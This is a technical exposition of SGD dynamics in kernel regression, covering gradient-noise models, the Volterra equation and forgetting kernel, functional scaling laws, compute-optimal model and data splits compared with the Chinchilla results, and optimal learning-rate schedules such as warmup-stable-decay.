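Suppose training has to cover 0.1 units of intrinsic time. One step at η = 0.1 adds noise of covariance 0.01 Σ/B. Two steps at η = 0.05 add 2 × 0.0025 Σ/B, half as much. One step at η = 0.1 with twice the batch size also halves the noise. Both options use 2B examples, but the larger batch needs half as many steps. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the equation to study batch sizes that change while the learning rate stays constant.

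### Noise proportional to risk times curvature

The equation is still hard to solve because Σ(v) depends on the weights. For a single example, the gradient with respect to weight j is the student's error on that example multiplied by the feature φ_j(x). The mean squared error is 2E + σ² = 2R, where E is the excess risk, and the mean of φ_j² is λ_j. If the error and the feature were independent, the mean squared gradient would be 2Rλ_j. Since λ_j is also the curvature (second derivative) of the population risk along weight j, the variance of the gradient noise is roughly proportional to the risk times the curvature.

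The error and the feature are not quite independent, because the error itself contains φ_j. For normally distributed features, the calculation in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* gives the exact variance:

Σ_jj = λ_j (2E + σ²) + λ_j² (v_j − θ*_j)²

The last term is at most 2Eλ_j, since λ_j (v_j − θ*_j)² is one of the terms that add up to 2E. The variance therefore lies between λ_j (2E + σ²) and λ_j (4E + σ²). The same bounds hold in every other direction, with that direction's curvature in place of λ_j.

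In the two-feature example, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient at the start of training is −1 for the first weight and −0.01 for the second. The noise in a single-example gradient has a variance of 2.02 on the first weight and 0.0103 on the second. The second weight receives less noise, but the standard deviation of its noise is 10 times the size of its gradient, compared with 1.4 times for the first weight.

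The formula also shows that the noise has two sources. Label noise contributes σ²λ_j however well the student has learned. The rest, called mini-batch noise, comes from the student's own errors, which vary from batch to batch, and disappears as E goes to zero.

Li and colleagues assume that the features are hypercontractive, meaning that their fourth moments are comparable to products of their second moments. The features need not be normally distributed, and the bounds then hold with other constants. The condition excludes features that are almost always zero, such as an indicator for a rare word. If a student's only feature equals 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, the mini-batch noise is 1/p − 1 times the estimate 2Eλ_j, or 999 times the estimate for p = 0.001. Wang and colleagues, in their work on SignSGD, cite observations that gradient noise lines up with curvature in deep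 networks too, not only in kernel regression.

### The Volterra equation

Let D_j be the expected value of (v_j − θ*_j)², the mean squared error in weight j. Over a short time dt, the drift shrinks D_j by a factor of 1 − 2λ_j dt and the noise adds γΣ_jj dt. (The rule that justifies this step for an SDE is Itô's formula.) Therefore

dD_j/dt = −2λ_j D_j + γ Σ_jj

and, since the student starts from zero weights,

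D_j(t) = |θ*_j|² e^(−2λ_j t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ_j (t−z)) γ(z) Σ_jj(z) dz

The noise from time z decays at the same rate as the student's original error, because gradient descent pulls the weight back towards the teacher's value at a rate λ_j, whatever moved it away.

The excess risk is ½ Σ_j λ_j D_j plus the part of the target that a student with M features cannot learn. Substituting λ_j (2E + σ²) for Σ_jj gives

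E(t) ≈ E₀(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K_M(t−z) γ(z) (E(z) + σ²/2) dz

where E(t) is now the expected excess risk, E₀(t) is the excess risk without gradient noise, and

K_M(t) = Σ_(j≤M) λ_j² e^(−2λ_j t)

Li and colleagues call K_M the forgetting kernel. It measures how much the noise from one moment still adds to the loss after a further intrinsic time t, and it is unrelated to the similarity kernel K(x, x'). The eigenvalue appears squared because it scales both the amount of noise that the weight receives and the loss that an error in that weight adds.

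In the two-feature example, the noise from a single step adds 10,000 times as much risk through the first weight as through the second. After five units of intrinsic time, the first weight's contribution has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second's by only 10 percent. The second weight then accounts for about two thirds of the small risk that remains from that step.

This is a Volterra equation, meaning that the unknown function also appears inside an integral over earlier times. It describes a feedback loop in which the loss determines how much noise SGD adds, and that noise raises the later loss. One equation is enough for infinitely many modes because each mode's noise depends on the others only through the total risk. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* makes the same observation about SGD on a fixed data set.

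Courtney Paquette, Elliot Paquette and their co-authors developed this description of SGD before Li and colleagues used it. *SGD in the Large* (2021) proved that, as a least-squares problem grows, the loss of SGD on a fixed data set converges to the solution of a Volterra equation. The kernel in that equation has the same form, an average of x² e^(−2ηxt) over the eigenvalues x, for learning rate η and time t. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* added the SDE and compared the theory with least-squares training on the 60,000 MNIST images, where the equation matched the training loss of a single run. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) showed that both the training and the population risk stay close to the solution of such an equation in high dimensions. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (Collins–Woodfin and Paquette, 2023) proved a version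 for one-pass SGD on single examples, with a learning rate that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Paquette and colleagues then wrote the equation in discrete steps for a student with random features and power-law eigenvalues, and its numerical solution matched their SGD runs.

A Volterra equation is easy to solve numerically, but it does not show how the loss depends on the schedule, the model size or the exponents, so Li and colleagues needed an explicit solution.

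### Why the first correction is enough

Collect everything in the Volterra equation that does not depend on the unknown loss into a function g, which contains the noiseless excess risk and the contribution of label noise. Let T be the operation that takes a loss curve and returns the extra loss from the mini-batch noise it generates. The equation is then E = g + TE. Substituting the right-hand side into itself again and again gives

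E = g + Tg + T²g + T³g + …

The errors in g generate gradient noise, and Tg is the extra loss from that noise. This extra loss generates more noise, which adds T²g, and so on.

Each round is smaller than the one before if the noise level γ is low. The forgetting kernel, integrated over all time, equals half the sum of the eigenvalues. With β = 2 and λ_j = j^(−2) this sum is 1.64, so at a constant γ of 0.1 each round eventually adds 8.2 percent of the previous one. Label noise alone then raises the excess risk to 8.2 percent of the noise floor σ²/2, and the later rounds together bring it to 9.0 percent. If γ times the sum of the eigenvalues exceeded 2, each round would be larger than the last and the loss would grow without limit. Paquette and colleagues give the equivalent condition for discrete steps, that their kernel must sum to less than 1.

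Small rounds are not enough to justify stopping after Tg, because a later term might fade more slowly than the earlier ones and eventually dominate. This is where power laws help. The second round depends on how noise passes through an intermediate time w, so it involves the convolution

(K∗K)(t) = ∫₀ᵗ K(t−w) K(w) dw

Either w or t − w is at least t/2, so one of the two factors is no larger than K(t/2). For a power law t^(−a), K(t/2) is only 2^a times K(t), and the exponent a of the forgetting kernel is always below 2. The other factor integrates to at most half the sum of the eigenvalues. Putting these together,

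(K∗K)(t) ≤ 4 (Σ_j λ_j) K(t)

Noise that has gone through two rounds therefore fades at least as fast as noise that has gone through one, up to a constant. If γ is small enough, each term after Tg is at most a fixed fraction of the one before it, so the whole series sums to within a constant factor of g + Tg.

The argument would fail for an exponential kernel because an exponential, unlike a power law, changes by more than a constant factor when time doubles. Suppose K(t) = e^(−2t), the kernel of a single mode with eigenvalue 1, with no label noise and a constant γ of 0.1. If the noiseless risk is also proportional to e^(−2t), the Volterra equation gives a loss proportional to e^(−1.9t). Keeping only the first correction gives a loss proportional to e^(−2t)(1 + 0.1t) instead. At t = 50 the true solution is about 25 times larger than this approximation, and the ratio keeps growing.

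Paquette and colleagues had already bounded the solution using the gradient-descent term and its first correction, for a constant learning rate and noiseless labels. The new step was to allow learning-rate schedules and label noise.

### The law

With power-law eigenvalues and coefficients, the result is

excess risk ≈ M^(−sβ) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t−z) [e(z) + σ²] γ(z) dz

with e(t) = (1+t)^(−s) and K(t) = (1+t)^(−(2−1/β)). The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants.

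The first two terms describe noiseless training. The term M^(−sβ) is the student's error floor, also called the approximation error, and e(t) is the signal-learning term. The integral adds up the gradient noise from all of training. At time z, SGD adds noise in proportion to γ(z)(e(z) + σ²), where e(z) comes from mini-batch sampling and σ² from label noise, and K(t−z) is the fraction of that noise remaining at time t.

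The exponent of K follows from the same moving boundary that gives t^(−s) for the signal. After an intrinsic time t, the noise has mostly decayed in modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/β) modes, and has hardly changed in the rest. The remaining noise is proportional to the sum of λ_j² = j^(−2β) over the remaining modes, which is about (t^(1/β))^(1−2β) = t^(−(2−1/β)).

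*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the integral as a sum over steps. For a batch size of 1 and constant label noise, step j adds noise proportional to η_j², which the kernel then reduces as intrinsic time accumulates. Lowering the learning rate adds less new noise but also slows the decay of old noise, because intrinsic time passes more slowly.

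The following example uses β = 2, s = 0.5, σ = 1 and a batch size of 1, with every hidden constant set to 1. It ignores the model-size term and the mini-batch part of the noise. Training runs for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, then for another 1,000 steps at either 0.1 or 0.01.

| Training | Intrinsic time | Unlearned signal | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at 0.1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.280 |
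| 1,000 more at 0.1 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.186 | 0.256 |
| 1,000 more at 0.01 instead | 110 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.150 |

Lowering the learning rate nearly halves the excess risk, almost entirely by reducing the noise that the student accumulated earlier. At a constant learning rate, the noise term levels off at a value proportional to η/B.

Without label noise, the excess risk does not level off at a constant learning rate, because the mini-batch noise shrinks along with the student's errors. The risk falls as t^(−s) when s is at most 2 − 1/β. For easier targets, with larger s, the noise left from early training fades more slowly than the signal error, so the risk falls only as t^(−(2−1/β)).

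### Why a richer kernel forgets more slowly

A smaller β makes a given target relatively easier to learn, but it also slows the forgetting of noise, since 2 − 1/β falls. The two kernels compared earlier, with a target of α = 1, show both effects:

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source exponent s | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Exponent of the forgetting kernel | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Reduction in signal error when t grows 100-fold | 10 times | 40 times |
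| Reduction in old noise when t grows 100-fold | 1,000 times | 250 times |
| Noise level γ at which the loss diverges | 1.2 | 0.44 |

Both effects come from the number of modes with small eigenvalues. The kernel with β = 2 has 7 modes with eigenvalues between 0.005 and 0.02, and the kernel with β = 1.25 has 47. The student is learning these modes around t = 100, and having more of them lets it capture more of the target in the same time. But SGD also adds noise to each mode, and that noise decays no faster than the student learns the mode. The kernel with β = 1.25 therefore has more noise left at this stage.

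The last row of the table comes from the condition that γ times the sum of the eigenvalues must stay below 2. Without noise, the limit on the learning rate is 2/λ₁, which is 2 for both kernels. With noise, the limit depends on all the eigenvalues, not only the largest, so it is lower for a richer kernel. As β approaches 1, the sum of the eigenvalues grows without bound and the largest workable γ goes to zero.

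### Up to constant factors

The hidden constants can be large. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, the true noiseless excess risk at t = 100 is 0.0157, while e(100) is 0.0995, about 6 times larger. For label noise that entered long ago, the law with all its constants set to 1 overstates the remaining contribution by a factor of about 30. (Both figures follow from replacing the sums over modes by integrals and keeping the constants.)

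Because the two factors differ, the law also gets the balance between signal and noise wrong without the constants. It can predict how the best learning rate should change when the amount of data grows tenfold, but not the learning rate itself. It also describes the loss averaged over many runs, and a single run in a low-dimensional problem can differ greatly from that average.

### Conditions

The proof assumes power-law eigenvalues and target coefficients, hypercontractive features, and a teacher whose features outnumber the student's by at least a constant factor. It also assumes that γ is below a small constant inversely proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. This limits only η/B, so a large enough batch satisfies it at any learning rate. But actual SGD diverges when η exceeds 2/λ₁, whatever the batch size. The SDE does not reproduce this divergence because its drift is continuous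 and cannot overshoot, so applying the law to SGD also requires a small η.

For a student with the top M features, Li and colleagues proved several versions:

| Task | Label noise | Times covered | Form of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 1 − 1/β | any | all | as above |
| any s | any | up to about M^β | as above |
| any s | of order 1 or more | all | with sums over M modes in place of e and K |
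| s ≤ 2 − 1/β | none | all | with sums over M modes in place of e and K |

By time M^β the student has reached its error floor, and further training only adds or removes noise. After that, K_M falls exponentially, so the doubling argument no longer applies. For easy tasks with arbitrary label noise, Li and colleagues give only bounds on the excess risk after time M^β. Up to constants, the excess risk is at least the value from the sums over M modes and at most the value from the infinite-width formulas.

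With high probability, the same results hold for a student with M random features if s is at most 1, which is also the bound on s in the noiseless case.

### Simulations

Li and colleagues tested the law on SGD with discrete steps. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, they averaged the loss over 1,000 runs for each of three learning-rate schedules: cosine, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), and cyclic. The formula followed the average loss closely in all three cases. Under WSD, the loss fell slowly while the learning rate was constant, dropped sharply when the learning rate began to decay, and finished lower than under the cosine schedule.

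They also varied s between 0.5 and 1 and β between 1.5 and 5, which covers both easy and hard tasks. Teacher and student shared the same 128 features, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 3. For each setting they averaged 200 runs of 10,000 steps with a batch size of 1.

These tests check the shape of the curves, because Li and colleagues fitted three coefficients, one each for the signal term, the mini-batch noise and the label noise, by least squares to the same average curves that they compared with the formula. The exponents s and β were fixed, and the wrong exponents would generally give the wrong shape, particularly under a cyclic schedule.

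The experiments test some terms of the law well and others poorly. The student had all the teacher's features, so the approximation error M^(−sβ) was zero and the runs did not test it. At β = 4, M^β is about 270 million, far more intrinsic time than 10,000 stable steps can reach, so those runs do not test the law beyond M^β. The label noise had a variance of 9, while the unlearned target contributed an initial mean squared error of between 1 and 2. Nearly all the gradient noise came from the labels, so the curves are a weak test of the mini-batch term.

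Li and colleagues ran a further test without fitted coefficients. They set every constant in the law to 1, computed the final excess risk for a range of data budgets under constant, exponentially decaying and WSD-like learning rates, and compared these predictions with the average of 200 SGD runs. The SGD losses closely followed the predicted scaling for all three schedules. The unknown constants matter much less in this test, since they shift a power law up or down on a log-log plot without changing its slope.

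## How the final loss scales with model size, data and compute

For any given learning-rate schedule, the FSL reduces to a formula for the final loss as a function of model size and data, like the Chinchilla law. A constant learning rate is the simplest case.

### The law for a constant learning rate

A run on D examples with batch size B takes D/B steps. At a learning rate η it covers an intrinsic time of ηD/B = γD, where γ = η/B, so the signal-learning term ends at (γD)^(−s). The label noise levels off at about γσ² times β/(β−1), the integral of the power-law forgetting kernel. If σ² is of order 1 or more, the mini-batch noise changes the total only by a constant factor. Li and colleagues therefore obtain

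excess risk ≈ M^(−sβ) + (γD)^(−s) + γσ²

The learning rate and batch size appear only through their ratio. Doubling both leaves the risk unchanged and halves the number of steps, which is the linear scaling rule that practitioners use. (It stops working when η nears the stability limit of 2/λ₁.)

A smaller γ reduces the noise but also slows learning. With σ = 1, the best compromise makes the signal and noise terms equal:

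γ ~ D^(−s/(1+s)), excess risk ~ D^(−s/(1+s))

For s = 0.5 both fall as D^(−1/3), so a thousand times as much data cuts the excess risk by a factor of 10. Without noise it would fall by a factor of 32. The student also needs about D^(1/((1+s)β)) features to keep its error floor below this level. With β = 4 that is D^(1/6), or about ten features for a million examples.

### Dividing a compute budget

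Computing the gradient for one example takes work proportional to M, so one pass over the data costs about C = MD. For a fixed C, a larger student sees fewer examples. The best split makes the error floor M^(−sβ) equal to the best risk for D examples, which requires D ~ M^(β(1+s)). Substituting this into C = MD gives

M ~ C^(1/(1+β+sβ)), D ~ C^((β+sβ)/(1+β+sβ)), excess risk ~ C^(−sβ/(1+β+sβ))

For s = 0.5 and β = 4, the model size grows as C^(1/7), the data grows as C^(6/7), and the excess risk falls as C^(−2/7). Multiplying compute by 128 doubles the number of features, multiplies the number of examples by 64, and divides both γ and the excess risk by 4. Intrinsic time therefore grows by a factor of 64/4 = 16, which is enough because a student of twice the size takes 2^β = 16 times as long to reach its floor.

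The following table uses C = 10 million, σ = 1 and all hidden constants equal to 1, with the best γ for each row:

| Features M | Examples D | Error floor | Signal and noise terms | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500,000 | 0.0625 | 0.0139 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 625,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0221 | 0.026 |
| 64 | 156,250 | 0.0002 | 0.0351 | 0.035 |
| 256 | 39,063 | 0.00002 | 0.0557 | 0.056 |

The best student size is about 16. A student a quarter of that size has nearly three times the best risk, while one four times that size has a risk only about a third above the best. This is because the floor falls steeply with M, as M^(−2), while the error from having less data rises only as M^(1/3).

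For a fixed target, the risk falls faster with compute C when the kernel is richer, meaning that its eigenvalues decay more slowly (smaller β). With sβ = 2, the risk falls as C^(−2/7) for β = 4 and as C^(−2/5) for β = 2. Li and colleagues use this to explain why large language models use compute more efficiently than small ones. Their explanation seems doubtful, because enlarging the student raises M without changing β. It works only if larger networks also have slower-decaying eigenvalues.

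### Why other analyses reach other exponents

Published analyses of nearly the same model recommend very different ways to split compute between student size and data. They differ mainly in how much extra data a student needs when its size doubles.

Paquette and colleagues assume noiseless labels and a learning rate that stays constant as the budget grows. Intrinsic time is then proportional to D, and a student with M features reaches its floor after about M^β examples. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, this gives M ~ C^(1/5), D ~ C^(4/5) and risk ~ C^(−2/5). They note that with label noise the same exponents hold until the noise limits the risk, after which more compute or more features do not help. Lowering γ as the budget grows removes this limit, which is the γσ² term, but it also slows learning and reduces the exponent from 2/5 to 2/7.

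A decaying learning rate avoids most of this penalty. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* includes label noise but halves the learning rate at regular intervals, so the accumulated noise fades before training ends. For hard tasks, the best split is again D ~ M^β, up to logarithmic factors. For easy tasks with s below 1, the best split is D ~ M^(1+sβ), and the starting learning rate must shrink as the budget grows.

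The same work offers an explanation for why the fitted Chinchilla law has no variance term. Classical statistics predicts one that grows with M, because a larger model fits more noise. With the decaying schedule, this term is about min(M, (ηD)^(1/β))/D, where η is the starting learning rate. For s = 0.5, β = 4, η = 1 and a million examples, it is at most about 0.00003, which is too small to show up in a fit when the unlearned signal contributes 0.001. The explanation depends on the student seeing each example once or a few times, and the simple law does break down for language models trained for up to seven passes over their data.

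Reusing the data until the student fits it exactly gives yet another split. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solve for the final weights directly, which amounts to unlimited compute. Their teacher's weights all have the same typical size, and their student uses random features. With noiseless labels and the best ridge, their simulations fit

excess risk ~ (1/M + 1/D)^(sβ)

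as long as M and D are both well below the number of features in the teacher. Examples and features play the same role, so the two should grow in equal proportion. Without a ridge this would be bad advice, since M = D is where double descent peaks.

| Analysis | Label noise | Learning rate | Use of data | Extra data when M doubles, for s = 0.5 and β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | yes | constant, tuned to the budget | one pass | 64 times |
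| Paquette and colleagues | no | constant, not tuned | one pass | 16 times |
| *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* | yes | decaying | one pass | 16 times |
| Maloney and colleagues | no | none (direct solution) | reused to an exact fit | 2 times, for any exponents |

MD is the compute needed for a single pass, but an exact fit by gradient descent takes many passes, so the last row is not a rule for dividing compute.

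### The phase diagram

The simple balance between signal and floor covers only part of the range of s and β. Paquette and colleagues work with random features, and at a fixed learning rate their loss for s > 1 has four terms:

t^(−s) + M^(−β) + M^(−1) t^(−(1−1/β)) + t^(−(2−1/β))

The first two are the signal and the error floor. The third, which they call distortion, arises because random features spread a small part of the target's leading modes over many slow ones. The fourth is the mini-batch noise left over from early training. Whichever two terms meet at the best model size determine the exponents. For β > 1 there are three phases:

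| Phase | Tasks | Terms that meet | Best M | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | s < 1 | signal and floor | C^(1/(1+β)) | C^(−sβ/(1+β)) |
| II | 1 < s < 2 − 1/β | signal and distortion | C^((1+sβ−β)/(1+sβ)) | C^(−sβ/(1+sβ)) |
| III | s > 2 − 1/β | noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2β))) |

In phases II and III, training until the distortion has gone wastes compute, because a larger student that stops earlier always does better. In phase III, setting t^(−(2−1/β)) equal to M^(−1) t^(−(1−1/β)) gives M = t for any s and β. Since D is proportional to t, M and D both grow as C^(1/2), which is the equal split.

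Four more subphases have β < 1, where the learning rate has to shrink as the input dimension grows. Two of these subphases also have M ~ C^(1/2). Paquette and colleagues suggest that this exponent may be universal and present it as a theoretical confirmation of the Chinchilla rule.

They also found that for β > 1 and noiseless labels, the largest stable learning rate and a batch size of 1 are best at every budget. Tuning γ therefore matters in Li and colleagues' law because of label noise.

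To test the exponents, they ran SGD on students with 200 to 12,800 features and applied two methods used on language models. On the boundary between phases II and III, the fitted exponents for M were 0.508 and 0.525 (predicted 0.5), and the loss exponent was 0.648 (predicted 0.643). Elsewhere, agreement took longer to appear. At sizes that take a full day on one A100 GPU, the measured exponents were still changing, especially near phase boundaries. Exponents fitted to a few orders of magnitude of language-model data could be changing in the same way.

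### The rule for language models

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways: they took the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, found the model size that minimized the loss at fixed compute, and fitted the additive Chinchilla formula. In that order, the three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data, so both should grow at about the same rate.

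Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that model size grow much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues disagree, and attribute part of the difference to the learning rate schedule. The earlier study used the same schedule length for every model and took losses from partway through as the losses of shorter runs. Those losses were too high, because a shorter run does better when its learning rate finishes decaying by the end. In kernel regression, the same error would come from counting gradient noise that a completed schedule would have removed.

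Later work mostly supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter but weakens the case for the formula behind it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 under all three readings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the raw data and found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.513 and the best amount of data as C^0.487. The additive formula fitted worse than more flexible regression methods, although these gave similar optimal splits. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the formula with one in which model size and data interact. On the Farseer runs, its best number of tokens per parameter falls as C^(−0.11), while the Chinchilla formula gives a nearly flat trend. The direction of this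 trend depends on the data set and the architecture.

The next table shows these results as growth factors for ten times as much compute. Its last two rows come from kernel regression, and one of them uses the decaying-rate law for easy tasks, with sβ = 0.34 to match the model-size exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

| Source | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 | 1.8 |
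| *Skaling*, Farseer data | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, three methods | 2.9 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Kernel regression, decaying rate, sβ = 0.34 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Kernel regression, constant rate, s = 0.5 and β = 4 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

The constant-rate example is far from every measurement, but its exponents were not chosen to match language data. With sβ = 0.34, the kernel model comes close to the result of Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, and its excess risk falls as C^(−0.145), compared with about C^(−0.15) in their fitted formula.

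The theory is harder to reconcile with the measured trend in the ratio of tokens to parameters. In all the one-pass results with label noise and β > 1, the data exponent is at most sβ/(1+sβ), which is smaller than the model-size exponent sβ. The best number of tokens per parameter must therefore grow at least as fast as C^(sβ/(2+sβ)), where C is compute. For sβ = 0.34, a thousandfold increase in compute should raise it about 2.7-fold. Schaeffer and colleagues instead find a nearly constant ratio that falls by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter with each tenfold increase in compute, within wide uncertainty. On the Farseer data, the ratio would halve over the same thousandfold range.

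This disagreement may partly reflect how researchers count parameters. When Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to every parameter count, which is roughly the effect of including or excluding embedding parameters, the flat trend sloped up or down. In the theory, model size is the number of features, which need not match the number of parameters. Maloney and colleagues point out that a random-feature network with one hidden layer has far more parameters than features, although in the lazy regime each trained parameter contributes one feature.

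Phase III gives an equal split but otherwise fits language poorly. Its excess risk falls at least as fast as C^(−1/2), an exponent about three times the measured one. It also assumes noiseless labels, whereas the next token in a text is never fully predictable. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts the irreducible loss of the Chinchilla models at 1.76. One of the subphases with β < 1 can match both the split and the loss exponent if sβ is about 0.36, but the match then depends largely on the choice of one adjustable number, and Li and colleagues' theory excludes β < 1.

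Kernel regression cannot predict the specific ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because its laws leave out constant factors. The empirical value is also somewhat uncertain. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports about 36 tokens per parameter from one fit to the Chinchilla data, and the coefficients of another fit in the same work imply about 24. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula with separate terms for training steps and batch size, like the constant-rate law. The best model sizes under this formula agree with those from a direct Chinchilla fit only over a fairly narrow range of compute, and the paper advises against using the formula to divide a budget between parameters and data.

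The rule also covers only the compute used in training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers train some models on far more tokens to get a small model that takes little compute to run. In kernel regression, counting the compute that the student uses on each input after training would increase the compute per feature, and the best split would shift towards a smaller student and more data per feature.

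## Learning-rate and batch-size schedules

A constant learning rate determines both how much of the target the student learns and how much gradient noise remains at the end. Lowering the rate during training can separate these two effects, because noise added early has time to fade and the last steps add little new noise.

### Constant, exponential and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Li and colleagues apply the FSL to three learning-rate schedules, assuming label noise of order 1 and a fixed batch size. With a constant learning rate, the best excess risk falls only as D^(−1/3) for s = 0.5 and β = 4.

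An exponential schedule multiplies the rate by the same factor at every step, taking it from a peak a down to a final value b. As a function of intrinsic time this is a straight line, because the drop at each step and the intrinsic time that the step covers are both proportional to the current rate. With intrinsic time u still to go, out of a total of T, the rate is b + (a − b)u/T. Multiplying by the forgetting kernel and integrating gives the remaining noise for a batch size of 1:

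noise ≈ b + (a − b) T^(−(1−1/β))

Setting b to a divided by the number of steps makes the first term negligible, but the run then covers less intrinsic time. Compared with a constant rate of a, T is smaller by a factor of the logarithm of the number of steps, so an exponential schedule over a million steps covers only about 7 percent as much. For s = 0.5 and β = 4, the noise falls as T^(−3/4) and the unlearned signal as T^(−1/2). The signal falls more slowly and limits the error, so the peak rate can stay near the stability limit however long the run is.

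Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) keeps the learning rate at a constant value a for most of the run, then decays it exponentially over the final fraction r of the run. The warmup doesn't affect the analysis. The stable phase alone provides a fraction 1 − r of the intrinsic time that a constant rate would give over the whole run, so the logarithm disappears. The remaining noise depends only on the intrinsic time T₂ of the decay phase and scales as T₂^(−(1−1/β)). The decay needs to last only until this noise is below the unlearned signal. In the example, a decay fraction of order D^(−1/3) log D is enough, which is about 14 percent of a million steps if all hidden constants equal 1.

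| Schedule | Excess risk, hard tasks | For s = 0.5, β = 4 | Reduction from 1 million to 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | D^(−s/(1+s)) | D^(−1/3) | 2.2 times |
| Exponential | (D/log D)^(−s) | (D/log D)^(−1/2) | 2.9 times |
| WSD | D^(−s) | D^(−1/2) | 3.2 times |

The WSD exponent is the same as for noiseless gradient descent, so label noise no longer slows the scaling. With a compute budget C, the risk under WSD also falls at the noiseless rate, C^(−2/5).

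### The best shape for the decay

These schedules were guessed first and then evaluated with the theory. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li and colleagues instead looked for the schedule that minimises the final loss among all N-step schedules.

Suppose the batch size is 1, the label noise has σ = 1, and the total intrinsic time T is fixed for now. The signal term T^(−s) is then fixed too, and only the noise depends on the shape of the schedule. Write the learning rate η as a function of intrinsic time t. A short stretch dt takes dt/η steps, so the schedule has to satisfy ∫ dt/η = N. The noise left at the end is ∫ K(T−t) η dt, where K is the forgetting kernel. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

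(∫ K(T−t) η dt) × (∫ dt/η) ≥ (∫ √K(T−t) dt)²

The second factor on the left is N, so the noise is at least the right-hand side divided by N. It reaches this minimum when K(T−t) η², the noise that one step leaves in the final loss, is the same for every step. A late step has little time for its noise to fade, so its learning rate must be small.

Let u = T − t be the intrinsic time still to go. With K(u) = (1+u)^(−(2−1/β)), the condition becomes η ∝ (1+u)^(1−1/(2β)). Each step reduces u by η, and solving the resulting differential equation shows that (1+u)^(1/(2β)) falls by the same amount at every step. In a long run it ends up close to zero compared with its starting value, so it is nearly proportional to 1 − z/N at step z. Therefore

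η(z) ∝ (1 − z/N)^(2β−1)

The exponent depends on the kernel, not the target. When β = 1.25, the exponent is 1.5 and the learning rate halfway through the run is 35 percent of its peak. When β = 4, the exponent is 7 and the halfway rate is under 1 percent of the peak.

It remains to choose T. With the best shape, the noise is about 4β² T^(1/β)/N. Balancing it against T^(−s) gives

T ~ N^(β/(1+sβ)), excess risk ~ N^(−sβ/(1+sβ))

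The following table is for an easy task (s = 1, β = 2), with a million steps and all hidden constants set to 1.

| Schedule | Peak rate | Unlearned signal | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| Cosine | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 |
| Best schedule | 0.0095 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

The best learning-rate schedule starts at almost 14 times the best constant rate and ends at 0.000025. It cuts the excess risk by nearly a factor of three. Cosine decay comes within about 10 percent of that result, even though it has a different shape.

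Early-stopped gradient descent on a fixed data set also achieves the exponent sβ/(1+sβ). This exponent is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster rate from N noisy examples for all targets that meet the source condition.

### Why hard tasks need a long constant phase

The peak rate in this solution is of order T/N, or N^((β−1−sβ)/(1+sβ)). For easy tasks the exponent is negative, and the peak falls as the run gets longer. For hard tasks it is positive. With s = 0.5 and β = 4 the best peak would grow as N^(1/3), and SGD would diverge. The stability limit therefore has to enter the problem as a constraint, and this is why the best schedule changes form at s = 1 − 1/β. (Exactly at the boundary, the hidden constants decide.)

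Li and colleagues show that the rate never rises during the best schedule. If a low rate came before a high one, swapping them would keep the number of steps and the total intrinsic time the same and give the larger amount of noise more time to fade. So if the rate reaches the limit at all, it starts there. Once it drops below the limit, the constraint no longer matters and the earlier condition applies, which gives the same decay with exponent 2β − 1. The result is a long phase at the largest stable rate followed by a decay, as in WSD.

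Lengthening the decay has a cost and a benefit. If it takes up a share r of the run, the student loses intrinsic time in proportion to r, which raises the signal term by about N^(−s) r. The remaining noise is about (rN)^(−(1−1/β)). Minimising the sum gives

r ~ N^(−((1−1/β)−s)/(2−1/β))

which is N^(−1/7) for s = 0.5 and β = 4. A run 128 times as long should spend half as large a share on the decay, although the decay still takes 64 times as many steps. This share is larger than the D^(−1/3) log D that WSD needs to reach the right exponent, because extra decay keeps lowering the noise for a while at little cost to the signal.

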